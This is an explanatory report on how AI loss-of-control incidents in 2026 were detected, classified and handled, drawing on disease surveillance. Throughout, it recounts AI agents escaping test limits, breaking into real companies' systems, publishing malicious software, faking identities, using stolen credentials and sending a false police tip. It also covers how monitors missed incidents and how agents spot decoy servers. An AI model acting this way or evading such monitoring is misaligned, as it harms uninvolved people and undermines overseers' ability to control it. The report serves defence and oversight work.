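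That is a generous allowance, but large evaluations can use it up quickly. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in a thousand, an evaluation with 20,000 agents will produce 20 false alarms. Staff who had to stop everything 20 times would soon look for ways around the rule. A sensible compromise is to stop only the flagged agent at the first sign, and the whole evaluation when a second agent shows the same sign. Gomez and colleagues have a similar criterion, modelled on EU rules for banks, under which several small incidents with one root cause count as a single larger one. Under that criterion, the message board that staff saw in May and the one that responders described in June might have counted as one incident.

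The calculation also assumes that a pause would have prevented the incident, which is far from certain. OpenAI repaired its server in early July, but agents were back on the internet soon after the evaluations resumed. A trigger for pausing therefore needs a matching condition for restarting. In this case, the evaluations should have resumed only after someone had both closed the route the agents had used and explained why they were behaving as they did.

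### What companies have adopted since the summer

The plan in OpenAI's August technical report comes close to such a trigger. It relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get past safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most severe alerts, such as one for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

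The important change is what happens when staff are unsure. Under the new rule, the run stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, whereas in June it continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The responders of 27 June could not have shown that nothing was wrong, because they had correctly traced the scanning to agents. If the 30-minute rule had covered the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the runs about five hours sooner.

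OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and says it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. New tools will let staff halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. This would address a weakness in the July response, when OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version of its research model.

Other parts of the plan were still intentions in August. OpenAI said it would define triggers by severity, and that they should cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past the security of outside companies. It also said it would decide which teams must respond and who has the authority to pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. These decisions cover most of what a plan needs, but until OpenAI publishes the severity levels, outsiders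 cannot tell how serious an agent's behaviour would have to be before someone had to stop it.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting these behaviours. The result is therefore good evidence that the company could catch a repeat of the July incident, but much weaker evidence that it could catch a different kind of incident.

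The plan also uses capability thresholds, though for a more modest purpose than Zhang and colleagues intend. OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training and evaluation runs where a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff thus decide how closely to watch a model based on its abilities, and when to step in based on its behaviour. This seems right, since a capable model may do nothing wrong for months, and test scores cannot show when it misbehaves.

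The White House has asked for something broader and less specific. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

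- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

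The accord had no dates at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

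All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. Self-policing could still help. If OpenAI had had an internal team to follow up problems, that team might have connected the May sightings with the June alert. But the four layers are about checking controls in ordinary times. They do not set a condition for stopping a model or name a person who must stop it, so a company could meet every deadline and still leave the decision to whoever is on call.

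### Exercises

Wasil and colleagues recommend regular exercises, as do Somani and colleagues. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four that RAND held in 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts.

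In the first stage of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second stage, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

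The players found that their response depended almost entirely on who was responsible. If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If an AI system that nobody controlled was behind it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, and in the first stage they did not know which response was right. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in July 2026, when it could not tell whose model had attacked it.

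The players identified some measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hospitals similarly took precautions against SARS before anyone had identified the virus. A plan can authorise such measures before the cause is known.

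The players were much less confident about carrying the measures out. In all four exercises, they wanted to shut down affected systems selectively, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so and did not know which systems to disconnect first. They also said the United States had not done the thinking needed for a detailed response plan. One group realised that the agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks on which any response would depend. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, since the response might need those machines. Every group wanted a back channel to China set up in advance, which Chatham House also recommends.

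The exercises are better evidence about what officials would want to know than about how a real response would go. Nobody had to disconnect anything, and imaginary staff gave the players their courses of action. The scenario also begins very late, after people have died, and by the second stage the agents are all over the world, so the exercise cannot test earlier decisions that might have stopped them. In 2026 an on-call team at a company had to make the first such decision on a Saturday, with an alert about network scanning and no sign of harm.

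That team could run two drills without involving ministers or robots. In the first, someone could plant a realistic warning sign in an evaluation, without telling the staff on call, and time how long they take to pause the evaluation. The second could start with an order to shut down one model everywhere in the company, and end when staff have found the last running version.

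## Watching for unexplained autonomous activity

A trigger is useful only if someone sees the sign meant to set it off. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Health services have several ways to detect a disease early, and each has a rough counterpart for AI.

### Four kinds of disease surveillance

Most disease surveillance is routine reporting, in which doctors and laboratories notify the health authority when they find a disease on an official list. This covers a whole country cheaply, but it is slow and misses everyone who does not see a doctor. The AI counterpart is a report to a regulator or a public database. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs point out in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, while an emergency response may need the information within hours or even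 minutes.

In active surveillance, health workers search for cases by telephoning hospitals, knocking on doors and reading old records. This finds more cases but costs more, so they do it mainly during outbreaks. A developer does much the same when it searches its agents' past transcripts, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident.

Sentinel surveillance relies on a small number of closely watched sites. These are often clinics that test their patients for influenza, but some health departments also keep chickens outdoors and test the birds' blood for West Nile virus. The nearest thing in computing is a decoy server, whose only purpose is to attract attackers.

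Syndromic surveillance tracks signs of illness before anyone has a diagnosis. Officials might count emergency department patients with fever or track sales of cough medicine. These signals come early but are vague. A rise could mean influenza or a new disease, and a rise in medicine sales could simply reflect a discount. For AI, the equivalent would be odd network traffic or an unexplained computing bill.

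Signals of an AI incident could appear in at least six places. How much each reveals depends on where the model is running.

| Where a signal could appear | Remote action | Escaped copy | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | Yes, in the most detail | Only the copying of the weights | No |
| Cloud providers' usage and payment records | Only if agents take over a customer's account | If the copy runs on rented machines | If it runs on rented machines, but it looks like normal use |
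| Network traffic | Scanning and large transfers | The transfer of the weights, then little | Little |
| Decoy servers | If the agent attacks one | If the copy attacks one | If the model attacks one |
| Victims' security teams | If they have good monitoring | If they have good monitoring | If they have good monitoring |
| Public reports | If users or victims publish | Unlikely before it does harm | If users or victims publish |

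### The developer's own records

When a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can record everything an agent does and usually its written reasoning. Outsiders can see much less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities, took 24 from public documents and received two anonymously from companies. It grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases had elements of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively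 disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it.

That is encouraging, but METR's method of finding cases favours this conclusion. An agent that had erased its traces would probably not be on the list, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The total of 44 also does not measure how common such behaviour is. METR's own tests produced more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and it included only the most interesting. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and that number may reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models behave. By October 2026, METR was warning that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wanted companies to protect their monitoring tools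 as critical security infrastructure.

Companies also have to use the monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, at Anthropic or in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Monitoring that is in place still has gaps. Staff of METR and Redwood Research found several new ones when they spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

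In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a US senator asked OpenAI to explain how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A common log would give AI something closer to routine disease reporting. Outsiders now learn mostly what each company chooses to publish.

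These methods help little once a model is running outside the developer's systems. If someone copies the weights, the developer may notice the transfer, because a leading model's weights make a very large file, but will not see what the copy does afterwards. With an openly released model, only the people running it can keep records, and they may have no reason to.

### Cloud providers and network operators

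An escaped copy of a large model needs powerful chips. It has to rent them from a cloud provider or use the account of a customer who does, unless it runs on hardware that someone already owns. The provider would then have a record of the account holder's name, the payment method, the number of chips, how long they ran and how much data went in and out. The provider would not normally know what the chips were computing.

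Providers could still see suspicious patterns, such as a new customer renting dozens of chips with a stolen card or an old customer's bill rising tenfold overnight. The most likely explanation in both cases is ordinary crime, since thieves often use other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. But providers want to stop thieves too, so these patterns are worth investigating even if an AI system is almost never the cause.

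Policy proposals have concentrated on checking cloud customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Even in force, such a rule would be a poor way to find escaped copies, because the reports would cover training, while a copy only has to run a model and might well use an American customer's account.

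Identity checks make it harder for a copy of a model to open its own account, but they don't stop an agent from taking over someone else's. When OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's application in July, an identity check would only have confirmed that the customer was genuine. To detect that kind of intrusion, the provider or the customer has to notice a change in how the account is used.

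Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes using AI to watch for unexplained activity. A "defensive" model would learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and start containing them before any human noticed. Banks already use similar models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, but they have records of a vast number of frauds. Cloud companies have no comparable record of escaped AI copies, so their models would have to flag anything unusual, including the unusual things customers do every day.

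Network operators usually have even less information, because most internet traffic is encrypted. They can see how much data moves, when, and where it goes, which is enough to detect a very large transfer or a machine scanning its neighbours. OpenAI's security tool detected this kind of scanning on 27 June. An agent that uses popular websites normally is much harder to detect, and an openly released model on someone's own computer may produce no traffic until it attacks something.

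### Decoy servers

Security researchers have used decoy servers, or honeypots, for decades. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) adapted them to look for AI agents. The researchers set up deliberately vulnerable servers and hid instructions there that only a language model or a person could follow, such as a request to run an odd command. Ordinary attack programs don't respond to these instructions. A person might follow them but needs several seconds to read and type, whereas the researchers' own AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that follows them quickly is therefore probably an AI agent.

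The researchers put the decoys at ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some names suggesting government systems. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in and found eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since it often took more than ten seconds between commands. These results date from January 2025, so they are a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has since recorded more than 16.6 million interactions.

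Hidden instructions are also becoming less reliable, because developers train their models to ignore them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, therefore tried a different kind of decoy that makes attackers do some work before they get what they came for. One version releases fake access keys only after the visitor has written a note explaining the change it wants to make. These notes differ between models in wording, organisation and detail, so the researchers compare each one with samples from known models to try to identify the model that wrote it. Some decoys also ask the visitor to name its model.

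With 15 candidate models, this method picked the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. In a separate test it identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, in 92 per cent of runs. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, their stated names became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them.

Hugging Face could have used such a technique in July, when it did not know whose model had attacked it. But most of the agents were running on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so nobody outside the company would have had samples of its writing. The method would have matched the model's notes to whichever known model wrote most similarly, which might have been another OpenAI model or one from a different company.

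An attacker also has to come across a decoy in the first place. If a fraction *d* of all possible targets are decoys, and an attacker picks *n* targets at random, the chance that it hits at least one decoy is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If one target in a thousand is a decoy, a worm that tries 700 machines has about an even chance of hitting one, and a worm like Code Red would try that many very quickly. The July agents were far more selective. The Decoder reports that they compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, and with five randomly chosen targets the chance falls to about one in 200. But the agents were looking for clues about a particular test, so only a decoy that seemed to hold such clues would have attracted them.

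Some agents can recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI system for probing security identified 97 per cent of one set of decoys after its users told it what to look for, compared with 19 per cent without that help. Systems that behave differently when they suspect someone is watching would be a problem for any kind of surveillance, especially one that relies on decoys.

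Decoys have a considerable advantage over developers' logs because they work wherever the model is running, but they cannot show whether anyone is in control of it. On a decoy server, an agent following a criminal's orders may look exactly like one that has escaped its operator. Decoys are therefore better at showing how common AI attackers are, and which models they use, than at detecting a loss of control. The exception would be a model that its developer had never released, because finding one on a decoy server would almost certainly mean that something had gone wrong.

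### Victims who notice

The organisation under attack may be the first to notice, wherever the model is running, as Hugging Face was in July. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer, a human volunteer or employee reading the proposal, recognised the deception and refused.

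The Institute for Security and Technology warns against relying on this. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and an organisation with weaker defences might have suffered more damage. Intrusions can also go unrecognised for months. Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic evaluations that were meant to have no internet access. The first intrusion was in April, but Anthropic identified the incidents only in late July. In one of them, software the model had published ran on fifteen computers belonging to people unconnected to the test.

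Victims can also mistake an AI's activity for a human's. A small company that discovers a stolen password will probably assume that a human took it, change it and tell nobody. That may protect the company, but no one will connect its case with others. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency have listed ten voluntary practices for organisations, including detecting and reporting such incidents.

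### Incidents that people post online

The Loss of Control Observatory is the closest AI counterpart to the Health Canada surveillance system that picked up early rumours of SARS. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience built it, and the UK's AI Security Institute funds it. The Observatory searches social media for signs of AI systems scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers or users did not intend. It also counts related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

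Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the prototype, which covered posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant and left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, which required clear evidence and no equally plausible mundane explanation.
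4. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

That is about one incident for every 4,900 posts. Health Canada's analysts had an easier job, since about one item in 90 deserved a closer look. Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. Claude is about as good as an expert at scoring these posts, although experts often disagree about what counts as scheming.

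Most of the incidents were minor. Almost three quarters scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a popular programming library after he rejected a change it had proposed. Other incidents in the collection caused more serious harm, including the deletion of whole databases, but the researchers could not establish whether the cause was scheming or incompetence.

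The count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, almost fivefold, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7 times, so people talking more about scheming cannot explain the whole increase. It could still reflect wider use of agents, or users getting better at documenting what went wrong. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many times people used agents each month.

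The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) and Eastern Eye both report that the Observatory found more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. But the prototype had already found 319 in the month to 12 March, so either the number had fallen by June and then recovered, or the Observatory had changed its methods. The increase from June to July alone is not good evidence of a steady rise.

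Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their approach to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report side effects of medicines. Officials cannot verify every report, but they can use clusters of similar reports to decide where to investigate. The Observatory relies on posts on X from users who saw what happened and are free to talk about it, so it will miss incidents without such users. OpenAI's agents were working inside a company on an internal test, and an escaped copy may have no user at all. The Observatory is much better suited to public products, including openly released models, when they misbehave in front of their users.

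Other collections start from news reports. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to summarise articles and classify each event as an "incident", in which harm has occurred, or only a "hazard". A typical entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, classes the event as an incident because the models had got into companies' systems. The monitor is useful for finding out what happened, but the number of entries is a bad measure of the number of incidents. For example, the Observatory's 300 incidents in July appear as a single entry based on a news story.

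News-based collections also favour events that make good stories, and entries can take weeks or months to appear. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, included only a small fraction of their cases. Common Dreams reports that the researchers want governments to have dedicated bodies to watch for such behaviour, as they do for disease outbreaks.

### Whether detection has fallen behind

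After the summer's incidents, developers quickly tightened the security of their tests. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that this is not enough, because loss of control must be detected before it can be contained, and the ability to detect it has not kept pace with what AI can do.

The events of 2026 support only part of this argument as it applies to remote action. Anthropic took months to find its first incident, but OpenAI's alarm went off on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company's staff misjudged it.

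The argument for monitoring is much stronger for escaped copies of an AI model. Once a copy has left the developer's machines, finding it depends on a cloud provider questioning a bill, a victim recognising an unusual attacker, or the copy happening to attack a decoy. Health services would want better detection than this for a disease they expected to arrive.

Poor detection also makes it hard to judge how serious the situation is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, such as deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission, and a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which controls have fundamentally failed. The institute placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated or sporadic cases outside the laboratory. Since the levels depend on documented incidents, a low level can mean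 either that little is happening or that few people are looking, just as countries that test few people for a disease report few cases.

Even the documented incidents are hard to place on the scale. One criterion for Level 4 is that three or more warning signs occur in a single case, and the institute found three in the case of the open-source maintainer. Level 4 also involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and this case had neither, so Level 2 is defensible. But a government that wanted to tie its response to these levels would first need to know how many criteria a case must meet.

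Most of the burden of watching more closely for escaped copies would fall on people who have nothing to do with AI incidents. Companies and hospitals keep medical records, unpublished research and trade secrets on rented machines, and closer monitoring could expose them. If one cloud provider began inspecting its customers' work, many customers would move to a competitor that didn't, so no provider has much reason to go first. Smaller providers would also struggle to pay staff to do this.

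Syndromic surveillance offers a way to reduce the loss of privacy. Hospitals can report how many patients came in with a fever without naming them, and officials ask for more only if the numbers look unusual. Cloud providers could likewise start with billing and usage records, and inspect the contents of customers' machines only if something in those records needed explaining. When an account's use of chips suddenly jumped, the provider could ask the customer to confirm it, much as a bank checks an unusual payment with the cardholder. This would have a fair chance of finding a copy of an AI that was using a customer's account without the customer's knowledge, but it would miss a copy running on privately owned hardware or one whose operator would vouch for it.

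## Deciding whether an alarm is a real case

Outbreak investigators write down what counts as a case before they start counting. Without a written definition, each doctor reports whatever seems to fit, and reports may rise only because doctors have become more worried. Investigators can change the definition as they learn more about a disease, but then they have to sort the earlier cases again.

Reports of AI incidents don't share a definition of a single case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts three incidents, but one of them includes four separate test runs that attacked the same company. Counting those runs separately would give six. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes one incident that involved 10 runs and 19 separate actions. Comparing the two reports requires choosing a unit first. The most useful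 unit is probably the connected event, which counts all runs that attack the same target or build on each other's work as one case, because one team can deal with them together.

### A draft definition

A case definition for loss of control could have these levels:

- Suspected: a person or a monitor reports something that an AI system may have done outside its operators' limits. Nobody needs to know which system it was, or to have ruled out a human attacker.
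- Probable: records show that an AI system did it, and investigators know who was operating the system. The action broke the operator's rules or affected outsiders who had not agreed to it.
- Confirmed: a second source, such as the victim's logs, supports the operator's records. Nobody ordered the action, and the system either carried on for some time or did serious harm before the operator stepped in.
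- Not a case: someone ordered the action, the operator had allowed it, or it was a single minor error.

An operator who doesn't know what a system is doing can't stop it, so not knowing counts here as a lack of control. The draft mentions outsiders separately because operators often don't state their rules. In the tests that led to Anthropic's incidents, none of the prompts specified which computers the model was allowed to attack, so taken literally, they set no limit for it to break.

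The draft does not depend on what the AI system believed or intended. Anthropic took six weeks to give a considered answer to that question for its first three incidents, and its answer changed during that time.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own cybersecurity evaluations. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all such evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In each incident, the model had to find a hidden flag, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a test environment built by a partner company, Irregular, was connected by mistake.

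Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package that ran on fifteen outside systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

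Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target and tried to abandon the task, but couldn't because of a flaw in the test. It instead broke into an outside system, read one person's private information, and stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

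Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others at least as severe.

That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A scan that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about all four before it ran the wider search. It would learn more by planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts, without telling the people who run the scan, and counting how many they find.

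A milder event came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including one case in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to make up and perform tasks on randomly selected webpages, without logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent the police a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

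The model sent the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had also missed it, because it went to a spam folder. Anthropic considers this group of events significantly less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects. The tip does not contradict the result of the wider search, which was for incidents at least as bad as the known four. But it shows that a minor event can stay in the logs for months if nobody is looking for that kind.

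### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI found its incident through an alarm, three days after the behaviour began. In late July it was comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

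They found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5, from which the rest follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
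| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These shares are a poor guide to ordinary use, where the filters are on. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond the task's limits, but AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. The absence of unauthorised actions by the other five models is weak evidence in their favour, because 44 runs without one are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

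### The events sorted

| Event | At the first alarm | After investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning in OpenAI's network, 27 June | Suspected, then probable once responders had traced it to agents | Confirmed |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Suspected, with no known operator | Confirmed once the two companies had compared evidence |
| Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests | No alarm until the search of old records | Confirmed for the published software, at least probable for the rest |
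| AISI's test, July | Suspected | Confirmed |
| False police tip, 18 July | No alarm for 72 days | Not a case: a single minor error |

The first row matters most. OpenAI's responders had enough evidence on 27 June for a probable case, and under a written definition they would have had to record it as one, regardless of how serious they thought it was.

The police tip is harder to classify. Nobody disputes the facts, but the action was over once the model sent the form, so there was nothing left to direct or stop. Counting every such error as a loss of control would make the serious cases harder to find. Developers should still log these errors, because a cluster of similar ones may be the first sign of something worse.

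### How many alarms would be false

When real cases are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of transcripts that contain a real incident, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless transcripts that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A detector that caught all three but wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000 would raise about 141 false alarms, so only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. That is still manageable, since a few people can read 144 transcripts in a week.

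Checking every alarm by hand is impractical for 481 million transcripts. A detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would produce about 48,000 false alarms for four real incidents. At 20 minutes per alarm, checking them would take one person 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

A second stage changes this completely. Suppose another reviewer, human or AI, looks at everything the detector flagged and correctly dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms:

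| Transcripts | Real incidents | False alarms after one stage | After two stages | Time to check the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141,000 | 3 | 141 | 1 or 2 | Under two hours |
| 481 million | 4 | 48,100 | 481 | About four weeks |

Anthropic's first stage was much coarser than this. It flagged about 1.9 per cent of transcripts because it looked for any sign of internet access, and such signs are often innocent. Claude therefore had to do most of the filtering in the second stage. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million, people would still have had 9,200 transcripts to read.

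Extra stages also lose real cases. If two stages each catch 90 per cent of incidents, and their misses are unrelated, 81 per cent of incidents pass both. Later stages also cannot recover a transcript that never entered the search, and Anthropic missed the January incident this way.

Whether the reviewer sees the model's written reasoning also affects the result. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the first three incidents it had found. The monitor would probably have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with the reasoning included, and about 50 per cent when researchers left only the actions and their results. With the research model, by contrast, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it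 was causing harm. The safest approach is to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning and to investigate if either version raises an alarm, even though this produces more false alarms.

People also make mistakes at this stage. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that staff dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

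The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to look where incidents are common. About one run in 23,500 was part of an incident in Anthropic's first search, compared with one in 12 in AISI's test. A detector that wrongly flags one run in 1,000 would be expected to raise about 0.1 false alarms in AISI's whole test, so nearly every alarm would be real. Staff should therefore consider where an alarm comes from when judging how likely it is to be real. If an agent scans a network during ordinary office work, there may well be a mundane explanation. On 27 June, the agents doing the scanning were in the middle of a hacking test with some safeguards removed, so there was good reason to believe the alarm.

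### Whose agent it was

Victims usually can't take a case beyond "suspected" on their own because, like Hugging Face in July, they don't know whose agent attacked them. This matters because the developer of a runaway system will want to stop it, whereas a criminal will want to keep the attack going.

An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to which of these it is. While trying to publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. AISI's most active agent invented identities and disguised its internet traffic. Anyone dealing with either agent would reasonably have suspected a fraudster.

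In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 attacks by AI agents comes from a system that nobody is directing. If criminals triple their attacks and the number of runaway systems stays the same, the share falls to one in 58. A victim who assumes that a criminal is responsible will then be right more often and have even less reason to ask a developer.

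The developer's records can show whether an alarm is a real case if someone thinks to check them, as they did when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence. At Anthropic, a search of transcripts led to victims who had noticed nothing. Neither method works for an escaped copy, because the developer has no transcripts of what it does. Such a case could remain "suspected" however serious it became, so victims and cloud providers should not wait for confirmation before protecting themselves.

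### Misconfigured tests or failures of alignment

People still disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were. Anthropic at first called its own "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Anthropic had a reasonable case, because the models had been told they had no internet access, someone else had left the connection open by mistake, and the models were doing the task they had been set.

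By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm.

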